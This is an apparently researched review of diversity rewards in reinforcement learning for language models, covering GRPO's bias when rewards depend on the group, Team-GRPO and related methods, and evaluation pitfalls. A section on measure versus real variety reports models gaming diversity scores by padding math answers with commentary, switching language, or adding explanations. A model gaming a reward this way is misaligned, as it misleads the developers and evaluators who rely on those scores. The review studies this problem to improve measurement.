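Solati Dehkordi and Lampos made the only direct comparison, training DIVLM and DQO on the same prompts. DQO raised quality to 0.98 but left feature variety unchanged at 0.38. They also included DDPO, which gives unusual human stories more weight. Three people read five stories from each model for each of 30 prompts and rated every set from 1 to 5.

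| Method | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| DIVLM | 4.02 | 3.87 |

These ratings are better evidence for DIVLM than its scores on the features it trained on. DDPO's low quality may partly come from a limit of 700 tokens per story, since only 2% of its stories had an ending in the automatic test. The comparison with DQO is also somewhat uneven, because Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tuned DIVLM for this task but kept the DQO settings that Chen and colleagues had used on much smaller models. A larger α or a smaller number on the diagonal increased variety in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so tuning DQO might close some of the gap.

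## Does the training algorithm follow the diversity reward?

DARLING, PPR-GDE and the embedding-based reward of Albalak and colleagues all include diversity in the reward, then use a version of GRPO to turn rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues prove that this subtraction changes what the model learns when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group. Less than half of a typical diversity bonus then affects training, and none of it does when a group has only two responses.

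### Why subtracting the mean is usually harmless

An update makes each sampled response more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. Adding the same number to every possible response's advantage has no effect on average, because probabilities must add up to 1 and can't all rise at once. The algorithm can therefore subtract a number from each response's reward without changing the average update, as long as that number doesn't depend on the response. This can make training steadier. For example, subtracting 8 from rewards of 8.1 and 7.9 gives advantages of +0.1 and −0.1, so the update makes two small changes in opposite directions instead of two large ones in the same direction.

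With ordinary rewards, the groupmates' scores meet this condition, because a joke about coffee gets the same quality score whatever other jokes the policy samples with it. The group's mean also includes the response's own reward, but that only multiplies every update by (K − 1)/K.

A diversity reward violates the condition. If a response repeats the dark-mode joke, any other copy of that joke in the group gets a lower score, so the mean that GRPO subtracts depends partly on the response itself.

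### A response's own value and its effect on the others

Gao and colleagues describe each possible response y with two numbers:

own(y) = the average reward of y itself

ext(y) = the average total reward of the other K − 1 responses when y is in the group

The second is short for externality, the economists' word for an effect on others. On average, training then pushes each response up or down according to

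own(y) + α · ext(y)

α is the weight that a response's update gives to the other responses' rewards, relative to its own. To raise the group's average reward, α must be +1. Training without a group baseline has α = 0, and GRPO has α = −1/(K − 1) for a group of K responses. Because its α is negative, GRPO penalizes a response for raising the rewards of others in its group.

The proof takes four steps and only requires that the order of the groupmates doesn't matter:

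1. Fix one response y and average over everything the policy might sample alongside it. The average reward of y is own(y).
2. The groupmates' average total is ext(y), so their average mean reward is ext(y)/(K − 1). Subtracting it leaves own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1).
3. GRPO also includes the reward of y in the mean, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.
4. Making y more likely changes the total reward of the whole group, so the correct weight is own(y) + ext(y).

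With ordinary rewards, ext(y) is the same for every response and has no effect.

Suppose a policy tells joke A 80% of the time and joke B 20% of the time, and each response's only reward is the share of its groupmates that tell a different joke. In groups of four, the numbers are:

| | Joke A | Joke B | Advantage of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own value | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Total reward of the three groupmates | 0.84 | 1.44 | 0.60 |
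| Correct weight (own + ext) | 1.04 | 2.24 | 1.20 |
| GRPO's weight (own − ext/3) | −0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Joke B gets a high diversity score and also makes the copies of joke A less repetitive. GRPO subtracts part of the second benefit instead of adding it, so B's lead over A is only a third of what it should be.

GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its group, which Gao and colleagues call a tournament. The differences from the average always add up to zero. A response can improve its relative reward by raising its own reward or by lowering the others'.

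### Groups of two

The problem is easiest to see with two responses. Take the reward q · (1 + λd), where q is a response's quality, d is the distance between the two responses and λ is the weight of diversity. Unlike DARLING's product, this reward still gives repeated answers credit for quality. Subtracting the mean gives the first response the advantage

A(1) = ½ · (q(1) − q(2)) · (1 + λd)

The table uses λ = 2 and hypothetical qualities.

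| Pair | Qualities | Distance | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same good joke twice | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Two different good jokes | 0.8 and 0.8 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Two versions of a joke, one weaker | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0 | +0.15 and −0.15 |
| Two different jokes, one weaker | 0.9 and 0.6 | 1 | +0.45 and −0.45 |

When comparing two responses, GRPO treats two different, equally good jokes exactly like two copies of one joke. If one joke is weaker, the distance between them only widens the gap in their rewards, so the weaker joke is penalized three times as much when it is a new idea as when it repeats the stronger one. A larger λ makes this worse. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because with two responses it keeps only the sign of the reward difference.

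### When a larger coefficient repairs the loss

Suppose the reward is quality plus λ times the average distance to the other responses. GRPO then keeps this share of the diversity bonus:

(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

The share GRPO keeps is 0 for two responses, 1/3 for four, 3/7 for eight and 15/31, just under half, for 32. In a larger group, the mean depends less on any one response, so GRPO becomes more like training without subtracting the mean. Training without the subtraction keeps half of the total, because it counts a response's own diversity score but not its effect on the others' scores. If the bonus compares three responses at a time instead of two, GRPO keeps less than a third.

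For this kind of reward, a developer can offset the loss by multiplying λ by 3 in groups of four or by 7/3 in groups of eight. Developers often choose λ by trying several values, so some may have corrected for the loss without knowing it. In groups of two, no value of λ works, because multiplying zero by a larger number still gives zero.

Multiplying quality by distance causes a further problem. If two completely different jokes have qualities of 0.9 and 0.6, they receive rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 for that difference. The group's average reward depends only on the total of 1.5, not on how it is split between the jokes. But because the first joke receives 0.3 more, GRPO also pushes the model towards it. A larger λ strengthens both this push and the push towards variety, so in general it can't reproduce the correct update.

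How much this matters depends on the group size. Gao and colleagues calculated where training would end for small sets of hypothetical answers. The table shows the average group reward under GRPO as a percentage of the reward under the correct update, first with the default coefficient and then with the best one they tried.

| Reward | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality × same-or-different score | 0, then 0 | 88, then 100 | 93, then 99.8 |
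| Quality × graded embedding distance | 0.3, then 11 | 61, then 89 | 70, then 96 |

Gao and colleagues list DARLING among the methods that retuning can't fix. But DARLING uses a same-or-different score in groups of eight, and by their own calculation, retuning leaves a gap of only 0.2% in that case.

### Credit for improving the group

Their alternative, Team-GRPO, gives each response credit for what it adds to the group:

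A(i) = K · (mean reward of the group − mean reward of the group without response i)

The program removes response i, recalculates the rewards of the remaining responses as if they were the whole group, and compares their mean with the mean reward of the full group. The mean without response i can't depend on that response, so subtracting it doesn't bias the gradient estimate.

The table applies this to the four programming jokes from the DARLING example, which have quality scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. Each joke's reward is its quality times its cluster score, and the group's mean reward is 0.65.

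| Joke | GRPO advantage | Mean reward without it | Team-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark mode | −0.05 | 0.77 | −0.47 |
| Paraphrase | −0.05 | 0.77 | −0.47 |
| Managers | −0.05 | 0.57 | +0.33 |
| No idea | +0.15 | 0.50 | +0.60 |

GRPO makes the manager joke slightly less likely, but Team-GRPO makes it more likely because the group is worse without it. Team-GRPO makes both versions of the dark-mode joke less likely, although the group would benefit from keeping one, because each is redundant while the other is present. In a group with only one version, Team-GRPO could make the joke more likely.

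Team-GRPO needs no extra model calls when the reward compares responses in pairs, because the program can ignore one response's entries in the table of comparisons it already has. If a language model judges the whole group at once, it has to make K more judgements. In groups of two, removing one response leaves nothing to compare the other with, so the program estimates the missing value from the remaining response and other prompts in the batch. The updates are also noisier than those from a standard group baseline. At the same scale, their variance is 1.1 to 2.1 times as high for the tested group sizes of four or more, and about five times as high for groups of three.

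The group's average reward isn't always the right target, though. Suppose each response's reward is the share of its groupmates that it beats in head-to-head comparisons. Every win is another response's loss, so the group's average never changes, and the correct update for that average gives the model nothing to learn from. GRPO instead trains the model to produce winning responses, which is what a developer would want from such a reward. When the reward is for variety, the group average makes more sense as a target, because researchers usually judge these methods by the whole set of answers.

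### What happened in training

Gao and colleagues first tested the theory in a setting where they could measure the policy exactly. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to choose one of four lettered options with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and added a reward bonus for choices that differed from the rest of the group. The table shows how often each trained model chose the best option.

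| Training | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 100% | 88% | 80% |
| No group mean subtracted | 76% | 75% | 75% |
| Team-GRPO | 54% | 53% | 54% |

Every figure was within one percentage point of the prediction. As predicted, tripling the bonus in groups of four gave GRPO nearly the same policy as Team-GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation lowered the best option's share under GRPO to 70% in groups of four and 72% in groups of eight. Division therefore increased variety here, although it reduced variety in DARLING's experiments.

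A second experiment used survey questions from many countries. The model answered as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the reward favoured answers common in that country but penalized repeating another answer in the group. With two responses per group, the penalty has no effect under GRPO, leaving only a reward for the most common answer. After GRPO training, at least 90% of the model's answers were the same on 97% of the test items. Its squared error against the real survey results rose from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO reduced it to 0.08. With groups of eight, the error was 0.18 for GRPO and 0.08 for Team-GRPO.

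The open-ended experiment is the most relevant to writing. The researchers trained the same model on 4,000 WildChat prompts with the reward q · (1 + λD), where D is the average embedding distance to the rest of the group and λ = 2. They ran each method three times and tested the models on 400 NoveltyBench prompts.

| Training | K | Distinct, out of 10 | Utility | Quality of the first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
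| None | – | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO | 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO | 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

Training with GRPO made the model's answers less varied at both group sizes, despite the diversity reward. Team-GRPO increased variety only slightly, and it also improved the quality of a single answer, though GRPO's single answers were slightly better. If asked for a random prime number ten times, the GRPO model trained in groups of two would answer 23 seven times, while the Team-GRPO model would give six different primes.

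GRPO also moved the model further from its starting point, which alone could have reduced variety. Gao and colleagues therefore compared checkpoints with the same KL divergence from the original model. Team-GRPO still produced 1.12 more distinct answers and scored 0.84 points higher on utility in groups of two, with leads of 0.72 and 0.62 in groups of eight. It also produced more distinct answers at both group sizes when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge.

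In groups of two, raising λ from 1 to 2 lowered Distinct from 3.19 to 2.65 with GRPO but raised it from 4.01 to 4.56 with Team-GRPO. The reported runs with groups of eight all use λ = 2. A larger value might have closed much of the gap between the methods in those runs, since retuning GRPO raised its score from 70% to 96% in the calculation for graded distances.

The group size also limits how far the most dramatic results apply to existing methods. Those results come from pairs of responses, while the six methods with rewards of this kind that Gao and colleagues list all used at least eight. They tested pairs because other researchers have proposed training with two responses per prompt to save computation. Their paper dates from November 2026 and seems to have no published reply or independent replication yet. The identity is short enough to check by hand, but the training results come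 from one model family.

### The claim that the update was already unbiased

Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, had reached the opposite conclusion. Their method, Group-Aware Policy Optimization (GAPO), also computes rewards from the whole group. For a list of L valid answers, a valid response gets

1 − (f − 1/L)

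where f is the share of the group's valid responses that give the same answer. An invalid response gets −1. Suppose the list has four countries, and five of eight responses choose Japan while the other three countries appear once each. Japan's reward is then 0.625 and each of the others gets 1.125, so GRPO makes Japan less likely.

Anschel and colleagues argue that the usual update remains unbiased if the reward is finite, doesn't explicitly contain the model's parameters, and has no random noise that depends on them. A reward that included the policy's own probability for a response would violate the second condition. Changing the parameters would then change the reward formula as well as the responses, and the update would have to account for both.

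But these conditions guarantee an unbiased update only if each response gets credit for the group's total reward. GAPO gives each response its own reward and then lets GRPO subtract the group's mean. Leaving out each response's effect on the others' rewards changes α from 1 to 0, and subtracting the mean makes it negative. Gao and colleagues' proof seems to settle the disagreement on this point.

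The error probably does GAPO little harm. GAPO used groups of 32, which keep 15/31 of the bonus, and all its valid answers are equally good. Keeping only about half the bonus slows the shift towards rare answers, but there are no quality differences to counteract that shift, so the end point is still an even split between the valid answers.

The results fit this explanation. Anschel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to pick an item from lists of 4 to 12, and the models then chose almost evenly from lists on new topics. Training also raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average number of different answers from 24 to 147 when it was asked 500 times to name something in a category, such as a city. Writing wasn't part of the training, but it became more varied too. Average embedding distance over eight kinds of short text rose from 0.20 to 0.41, and for jokes alone it rose from 0.15 to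 0.37. All ten printed jokes from the original model were about scientists not trusting atoms, and five of the ten from the GAPO model still were.

*Sample What You Say* (2026) also notes that GAPO's reward counts each response towards its own frequency. The paper's own method compares each response only with the other responses, and it handles uneven targets, such as a coin that should land heads 70% of the time.

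### Other ways to give credit to a set

Two methods from earlier in 2026 already avoid the bias, although their developers focused mainly on mathematics. *SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each solution credit for how much the group's diversity score would fall without it. It adds this credit after GRPO has calculated advantages from correctness, so GRPO never subtracts the groupmates' diversity. Gao and colleagues show that SetPO's credit is a special case of Team-GRPO. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.8% with one attempt after training with SetPO, compared with 47.2% after ordinary GRPO.

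Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, score sets of solutions instead of single ones. A set's score is its average correctness multiplied by its number of different strategies, divided by its size. Training takes these steps:

1. The policy samples N solutions, and a language model sorts them by strategy.
2. A program forms smaller sets of n solutions from them. With N = 8 and n = 4, for example, there are 70 possible sets.
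3. Each set's advantage is its score minus the average score of all the sets.
4. Each solution's advantage is the average over the sets that contain it.

An incorrect solution can gain if it adds a new strategy to sets whose other solutions are correct. The average update is correct apart from its size, but the method needs more samples than the set size, so it can't score pairs when there are only two responses. Gao and colleagues applied the method to every pair within groups of four and eight in the survey experiment, and it did about as well as Team-GRPO.

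Orney and colleagues also trained a model with GRPO and a diversity bonus that sorted solutions by strategy in the same way. During training, the number of strategies among correct solutions fell with ordinary GRPO, stayed about level with the bonus and rose steadily with Poly-EPO. This fits the theory, but one of the two diversity rewards adds diversity to correctness and the other multiplies them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subtraction.

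*Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another method, for biological molecules. The method compares the diversity of several groups of molecules, then gives more of the credit to the molecules whose removal would most reduce their group's diversity.

However, a correct update doesn't guarantee the most variety. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared GAPO and SetPO with a matched GRPO control on a small model, across five kinds of task with five runs each. On the study's measure of solution diversity, GAPO gained 0.225 on average and SetPO only 0.066. GAPO counts how often each type of solution occurs, while SetPO uses embeddings, so how each method defines difference may have mattered more than how it assigns credit. The study's own method gained 0.320 by also keeping track of solutions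 from earlier in training. Even with a correct update, a group of eight responses can't include hundreds of valid solutions at once.

### Why DARLING worked anyway

DARLING used the estimator that Gao and colleagues criticize, yet it preserved variety in one model and increased it in another. Its group size explains much of this. At K = 8, α is only −1/7, so a response incurs only a small penalty for raising the rewards of other responses in its group.

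The earlier example with two jokes shows the effect. One has a quality of 0.9 and the other 0.6, and the reward is quality times the cluster score. Training without a KL penalty would settle at these shares:

| Training | Share of the better joke | Average reward, compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, K = 2 | 100% | 0% |
| GRPO, K = 4 | 70% | 84% |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 63% | 93% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 60% | 96% |
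| Correct update | 50% | 100% |

The correct update gives both jokes the same share because every pair of different jokes earns the same total. A user who asks only once would be better off with the more uneven split, so the policy with the highest group reward isn't necessarily the one a user would choose. At K = 8, the difference is fairly small.

Gao and colleagues also calculated that, for a reward modelled on DARLING's, GRPO would reach 83% of the best average reward with two responses, 90% with four and 96% with eight. The percentage depends on the answers, the distances and the coefficient, so their calculation for graded embedding distances gives only 70% with eight responses before retuning.

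Large gains are possible despite the bias. Albalak and colleagues used standard GRPO, including the division by the standard deviation, and their reward based on embedding distance still roughly doubled the number of clusters.

This doesn't explain why GRPO lost variety in the NoveltyBench runs, even with eight responses. The reward there, q · (1 + λD), still rewards quality when all the answers are the same, and DARLING's doesn't. Li and colleagues also used different models, a weak KL penalty, and a classifier instead of embedding distance. Any of these differences could have mattered. A direct test would train one model with DARLING's exact reward under both GRPO and Team-GRPO, but Gao and colleagues don't report one.

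## Is the gain real variety or a better score on the measure?

Correcting the update, as Team-GRPO does, makes training better at raising the diversity reward, but readers benefit only if a higher reward means more variety. A model can sometimes raise its diversity score with text that gives the reader nothing new, and a benchmark that uses a similar score would count this as an improvement.

### Padding that counts as variety

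Li and colleagues saw this happen when they tried a simpler version of DARLING on mathematics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward that multiplied correctness by the four-word score, the share of a response's four-word sequences that appear in no other response. The model often raised this score by writing in another language or commenting on the problem's difficulty. In one response shown in the paper, it reached the answer, 8, then added sections on which parts had been difficult, what it had learned and how hard the problem was.

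The arithmetic of the score shows why this pays. Suppose a correct solution has 300 four-word sequences, and 120 of them appear nowhere else in the group, for a score of 0.40. If the model adds a comment with 150 sequences that no other response contains, the score becomes

(120 + 150) / (300 + 150) = 0.60

The reward rises by half, although the mathematics is the same. Switching language can raise it even more, because a solution in French shares almost no four-word sequences with seven solutions in English, apart from formulas. Neither change affects whether a solution is marked correct, since the program checks only the final answer. Li and colleagues also trained their mathematics models without a KL penalty, so no term in the reward kept the model close to its original way of writing.

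The four-word reward may have hurt accuracy too. On OlympiadBench, which has 675 problems and is by far the largest of the four benchmarks, the model solved 40.0% with one attempt, compared with 42.3% after ordinary GRPO. The average over all four benchmarks fell less, from 23.4% to 22.5%, and with 128 attempts it was about a point higher than after ordinary GRPO.

Embedding distance can also reward padding. An encoder turns the whole response into one vector, so unrelated text at the end can move that vector. As a rough model, suppose the vector points midway between the directions of the solution and the added text. Two copies of a solution have a similarity of 1. If each copy ends with a different digression, and the directions of the solution and the two digressions are all at right angles, the similarity falls to 0.5. Chen and colleagues observed this kind of padding when they trained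 with DQO on mathematics using a reward for the final answer alone.

In both cases, the quality reward depended only on the answer. A reward model for open-ended text scores the entire response, so it should penalize a digression. This may be why the four-word score didn't lower the quality of DARLING's writing. But a reward model gives less protection against padding it rates highly, such as a plausible explanation.

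### New answers and new explanations

With DARLING's yes-or-no classifier, a new explanation for an old answer can earn as much as a new answer.

When asked to pick a random animal, the original 70B model chose a quokka in all four printed responses. The DARLING version chose an axolotl, a narwhal and two quokkas. One quokka answer mentioned the animal's famous smile, and the other described at length where the species lives. If the classifier treats the two quokka answers as different, they get the same credit for variety as the narwhal answer. On the leather-wallet request, the original model answered just "Amazon" each time, while the DARLING version wrote a paragraph about each shop.

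Li and colleagues don't measure how much these explanations contribute to the diversity score, but the choices also became more varied. The paper prints four responses to each of three requests for a single choice: a shop, a number and an animal. The original model made the same choice in all four responses to each request, while the DARLING version made three different choices. Across the 12 responses, the number of different choices rose from 3 to 9, whereas a classifier that treated every new explanation as a new answer would count 12. Removing the explanations from all the benchmark responses and running the classifier again would show the size of the effect in general, which three chosen examples can't.

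Diversity rewards don't always produce padding. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, a model trained with Team-GRPO and embedding distance answered a request for a random prime mostly with bare numbers. But Solati Dehkordi and Lampos considered distance too easy to exploit as a reward for DIVLM.

### When the reward and the test share their labels

DARLING's classifier and the one behind Distinct were trained on the same 1,000 labelled pairs, which came from the benchmark's own prompts, as Ismayilzada and colleagues note. Li and colleagues say the full set of labels covers 1,100 prompts, the same number as the benchmark. DARLING's reward classifier had therefore probably learned from answers to most of the test prompts.

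The policy never trained on these labels directly, but the two classifiers may make the same mistakes. If both treat a longer explanation as a new answer, training will encourage longer explanations, which will raise Distinct. The classifiers made 22 and 21 errors on the 100 test pairs. Both would be wrong on about 5 of the same pairs if their mistakes were unrelated, and on 21 if the mistakes overlapped as much as possible.

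Li and colleagues relied on Distinct instead of the benchmark's quality score because Distinct is based on human labels, while the quality score comes from a reward model, which a policy can learn to exploit. That is a good reason to doubt the quality score, but Distinct uses a classifier, which a policy can also exploit.

They also report a measure that doesn't depend on the labels, the number of distinct four-word sequences relative to length. For the 8B model, it was 93.9% before training, 92.8% after GRPO and 96.0% after DARLING. But this measure barely reflects the collapse in answers. GRPO cut the 8B model's Distinct score by more than half but lowered the four-word figure by only about one point. For the 70B model, GRPO raised the four-word figure from 91.7% to 94.6% even though Distinct fell.

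Albalak and colleagues found no clear change in variety after training with DARLING. Their test is more independent, but it had no quality-only model for comparison.

In the Team-GRPO experiment on open-ended requests, the overlap was in the quality scores:

| Role | DARLING | Team-GRPO experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Variety in training | Classifier trained on NoveltyBench labels | Distance between E5 embeddings |
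| Variety in the test | NoveltyBench classifier | NoveltyBench classifier |
| Quality in training | Athene-RM-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
| Quality in the test | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B |

Both Skywork reward models come from the same developer. They are built on different language models, but if they reward similar text, a policy that learns to score well on one will also score well on the other. This would affect utility, which includes quality, more than Distinct.

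### What an independent judge changed

Gao, Shi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had no role in the training reward, as a second judge. The table shows each trained model's score minus the untrained model's, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | Distinct, NoveltyBench classifier | Distinct, Claude | Utility, NoveltyBench scorer | Utility, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, K = 2 | −1.68 | −1.82 | −0.57 | −0.17 |
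| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | +0.23 | +0.27 | +0.60 | +0.44 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | −0.82 | −1.28 | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 8 | +0.22 | +0.06 | +0.67 | +0.34 |

GRPO reduced variety at least as much when Claude judged the answers instead of NoveltyBench's classifier, so the loss doesn't depend on that classifier. Team-GRPO's lead over GRPO was also slightly larger with Claude as the judge, at 2.09 distinct answers rather than 1.91 in groups of two, and 1.34 rather than 1.04 in groups of eight.

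Team-GRPO's lead in utility shrank by about half, from 1.16 to 0.61 in groups of two and from 0.56 to 0.26 in groups of eight. Some of the drop comes from scale, because Claude's ratings of the models' first responses were only about two thirds as high as the reward model's. That alone would reduce the leads to roughly 0.75 and 0.36. The rest could come from the shared Skywork family, the smaller set of prompts or the longer responses allowed in this test. All of Team-GRPO's leads remained clearly above zero, even when the models were compared at the same KL divergence from the original model.

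There is much weaker evidence that Team-GRPO makes a model's answers more varied than they were before training. The gain in groups of eight, as judged by Claude, was only 0.06 of an answer. The check supports the narrower claim that Team-GRPO avoids GRPO's loss of variety while improving the answers.

Adding another judge can't rule out a bias that most judges share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that even a perfect estimate of human preferences can keep the raters' bias towards conventional text, and Claude may well have a similar bias. Judges can also disagree about variety, as the five language models in *One Model, Many Modes* did.

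### Different answers with the same pattern

Some of the responses that Claude counted as different are close variations. When asked for the single best icebreaker question, the Team-GRPO model gave seven distinct answers in ten by Claude's count, compared with six for the untrained model and three for GRPO. But in the paper's summary, the ten questions are of only two kinds. Two ask about a skill the person would like to master instantly, and the other eight ask about something in the person's own life, such as a small win, a simple joy, or something they are quietly proud of or excited about.

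When asked to name a grey filly living in the mountains, the same model scored nine out of ten. Its names included Mistweave, Mistynose and Mistborn. The count is fair because these are different names, but it doesn't show that all three start from the same idea.

Patterns of this kind can be harder to notice in stories. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines two of them: the emotional arc, or how the feeling of a story rises and falls, and the type of opening, such as dialogue or a description of a place. The paper reports that variety in both still collapses when a model is trained with techniques intended to preserve diversity. Its preliminary diagnosis is that preferences implicitly favour certain patterns, and that training exploits and amplifies this tendency.

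Under DARLING's reward, stories could get full diversity scores while sharing the same emotional arc. Suppose a model writes eight stories with eight different plots. The classifier puts each story in its own cluster, so every diversity score is 1 and the reward equals the quality score. If the reward model gives 0.01 more to stories that move from grief to hope, training will favour that arc exactly as it would without a diversity reward. At β = 0.001, the KL weight that Li and colleagues used for open-ended text, the best policy would multiply the odds of the hopeful arc by exp(10), or about 22,000. Nearly every story could then end in hope, even if the plots remained completely different.

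Embedding distance would resist this only if the encoder placed stories with different arcs far apart. Li and colleagues argue in *Narrative Flattening* that existing remedies work with repeated words or embedding distances without specifying which properties of a narrative are worth preserving.

### Measuring one feature at a time

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measures features such as location separately. It asks models for stories that begin "Once upon a time" and calculates the entropy of each feature:

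H = −sum of p(v) · log₂ p(v) over every value v

where p(v) is the share of stories with that value. If half the stories take place in a forest and half in a village, the entropy is 1 bit. If nine out of ten take place in a forest, it is 0.47 bits, so entropy reflects the balance that Distinct ignores. Because each feature has its own score, varied locations can't make up for identical arcs.

By this measure, instruction-tuned models were much less varied than their base versions under every prompting method in the paper. Larger instruction-tuned models were also generally less varied than smaller ones. Most experiments on diversity rewards use models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so they may understate how much variety a large assistant has lost.

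Different ways of comparing whole texts can give contradictory results. Karouzos and colleagues found that stories from their final Olmo models had converged in meaning according to embeddings, but were still logically distinct according to natural language inference, which tests whether one text implies or contradicts another. Logical distinctness is weak evidence of variety in fiction, since two nearly identical stories can contradict each other just by giving a character a different name.

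Shypula et al. (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, report that preference tuning reduces variety of form but preserves variety of content. Karouzos and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that the loss of variety is in meaning rather than in words. Both studies may be right about what they measured. Shypula et al. worked with computer programs and treated two programs as equivalent if they gave the same output on every test, a rule that has no equivalent for stories.

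Feature scores cover only the features someone listed, and a model trained on such a list could learn to vary those features and nothing else. DIVLM's reward covers genre, style, tone and names, so a fairer test would measure emotional arcs and openings, which its training didn't reward.

### A stronger test

The most direct evidence would come from readers who had no part in developing the method and didn't know which model wrote which set. They would need to read the full texts, because a summary can remove the tone, the opening and the repeated phrases. In Chung and colleagues' human evaluation of DDPO, the raters were five of the paper's own authors, and they worked from plot summaries. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos had people read the actual stories, but used only three raters and 30 prompts.

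A study also needs enough prompts to detect a realistic difference. Suppose readers find the new model's set more varied on 60% of prompts, excluding ties. The study would need about 200 untied prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting this preference at the usual 5% significance level. With 50, it could reliably detect only a preference of about 70% or more.

Automatic measures would still be useful for comparing many models if they were trained on different data from the reward and the responses were similar in length. Scoring human answers to the same prompts would provide a reference point. Without one, a higher score could mean that a model's responses have become more varied than people's, or that they no longer address the request.

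Evaluations also need to measure quality over the whole set. A test of single answers would have favoured GRPO over Team-GRPO, although Team-GRPO had the higher utility over ten responses. A set of ten can also contain several responses that don't follow the request, so evaluations should report the share that do alongside the average.

Utility also depends on patience, which NoveltyBench sets to 0.8 and Li and colleagues list as 1 in their evaluation settings. In the earlier example of three different answers followed by seven repeats, raising patience from 0.8 to 1 would lower utility from 4.4 to 2.4, because early answers would no longer count more than late ones.

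## Does variety within a group make a model more original?

Most of the diversity rewards covered so far compare a response with others from the same policy, so a model can earn them by spreading its answers more evenly without finding any new ones. Albalak and colleagues go further and argue that rewarding a model's own unusual responses can't keep making it more creative, a problem they call the creative paradox. A creative response must be good and new to the model, but training makes the model give a rewarded response more often, so the response stops being new.

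Something similar may happen in people. *Does practice make perfect*, a set of three studies with 830 participants, found that the average novelty of people's ideas fell with daily creative practice. This is only a loose parallel, because practising a task is different from training on a reward for unusual answers.

### Where the argument holds

Recalculating the reward on fresh samples addresses part of the argument. DARLING's reward for an answer falls as that answer becomes more common, so training stops favouring a new joke once other jokes receive higher rewards.

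However, this reward does nothing to move the group as a whole. Suppose all the untrained model's answers have the same embedding vector, and consider two groups of new responses:

| Group | Distance between responses | Distance from the untrained answers |
|---|---|---|
| Variations on the old answer | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Variations on a new answer | 0.36 | 1.00 |

A reward for embedding distance within the group scores both the same, although only the second group has left the old answer behind.

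Rewarding departure from a reference set separates the two groups, but it also brings back the paradox. Albalak and colleagues collect the reference answers before training and never update them, so a new joke at a distance of 0.6 from all of them receives 0.6 for departure whether the model tells it once in a hundred times or every time. Only the diversity part of the reward discourages repetition. Albalak and colleagues suggest comparing responses with a growing record of everything the model has produced. The departure reward would then fall with repetition, but each training run would have its own record, which would make methods harder to compare.

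### Training a model to guide another

Their own method, creative priming, uses two models. A priming model reads the user's prompt and writes a short piece of guidance for it, called a primer. A response model then reads the prompt and the primer and writes the answer. Training changes only the priming model. Both models were Qwen3 8B in the main experiments, and training took these steps for each prompt:

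1. The priming model writes eight primers.
2. The frozen response model writes eight responses with each primer.
3. A program scores each primer and the responses it led to.
4. GRPO makes the primers with above-average rewards more likely.

The reward is the product of six numbers between 0 and 1, so a low score on any of them lowers the whole reward:

- the average, over the primer's eight responses, of departure times quality
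- the average embedding distance between those responses
- their average distance from the responses to the other seven primers
- a language model's rating of the primer, for example on how specific it is to the prompt
- the primer's average distance from the other primers for the same prompt
- its average distance from the primers for other prompts, which discourages generic advice

Departure is a response's average distance from eight answers by the untrained model. Quality is σ(r + 5), where r is a reward model's score. The reward model receives the user's original prompt without the primer, so a response that follows the guidance but ignores the request should score badly.

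Albalak and colleagues argue that the priming model can learn how to reach creative answers even though training never reinforces the answers themselves. But primers are also outputs, and training makes the successful ones more likely, so the reward needs terms that keep the primers varied.

A primer can also supply much of the answer. One prompt was about what a time traveller notices first. The primer included the example of a hand-carved wooden tablet glowing with blue light, and the response described a hand-carved obsidian tablet with faintly pulsing strands of metal. When the task was to write a dad joke, the primer included a joke of the form "I tried to …, but the only thing I …", and the response used the same form. Both primers contained example content even though Albalak and colleagues had instructed the priming model not to include any.

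### Counting answers that are new, good and distinct

The comparison includes DARLING and diversified GRPO (DGRPO), the reward based on embedding distance mentioned earlier. Both train the response model directly. DGRPO adapts DDPO to reinforcement learning by multiplying each response's quality by its deviation. The policy writes its own responses, so DGRPO doesn't need a collection of human stories.

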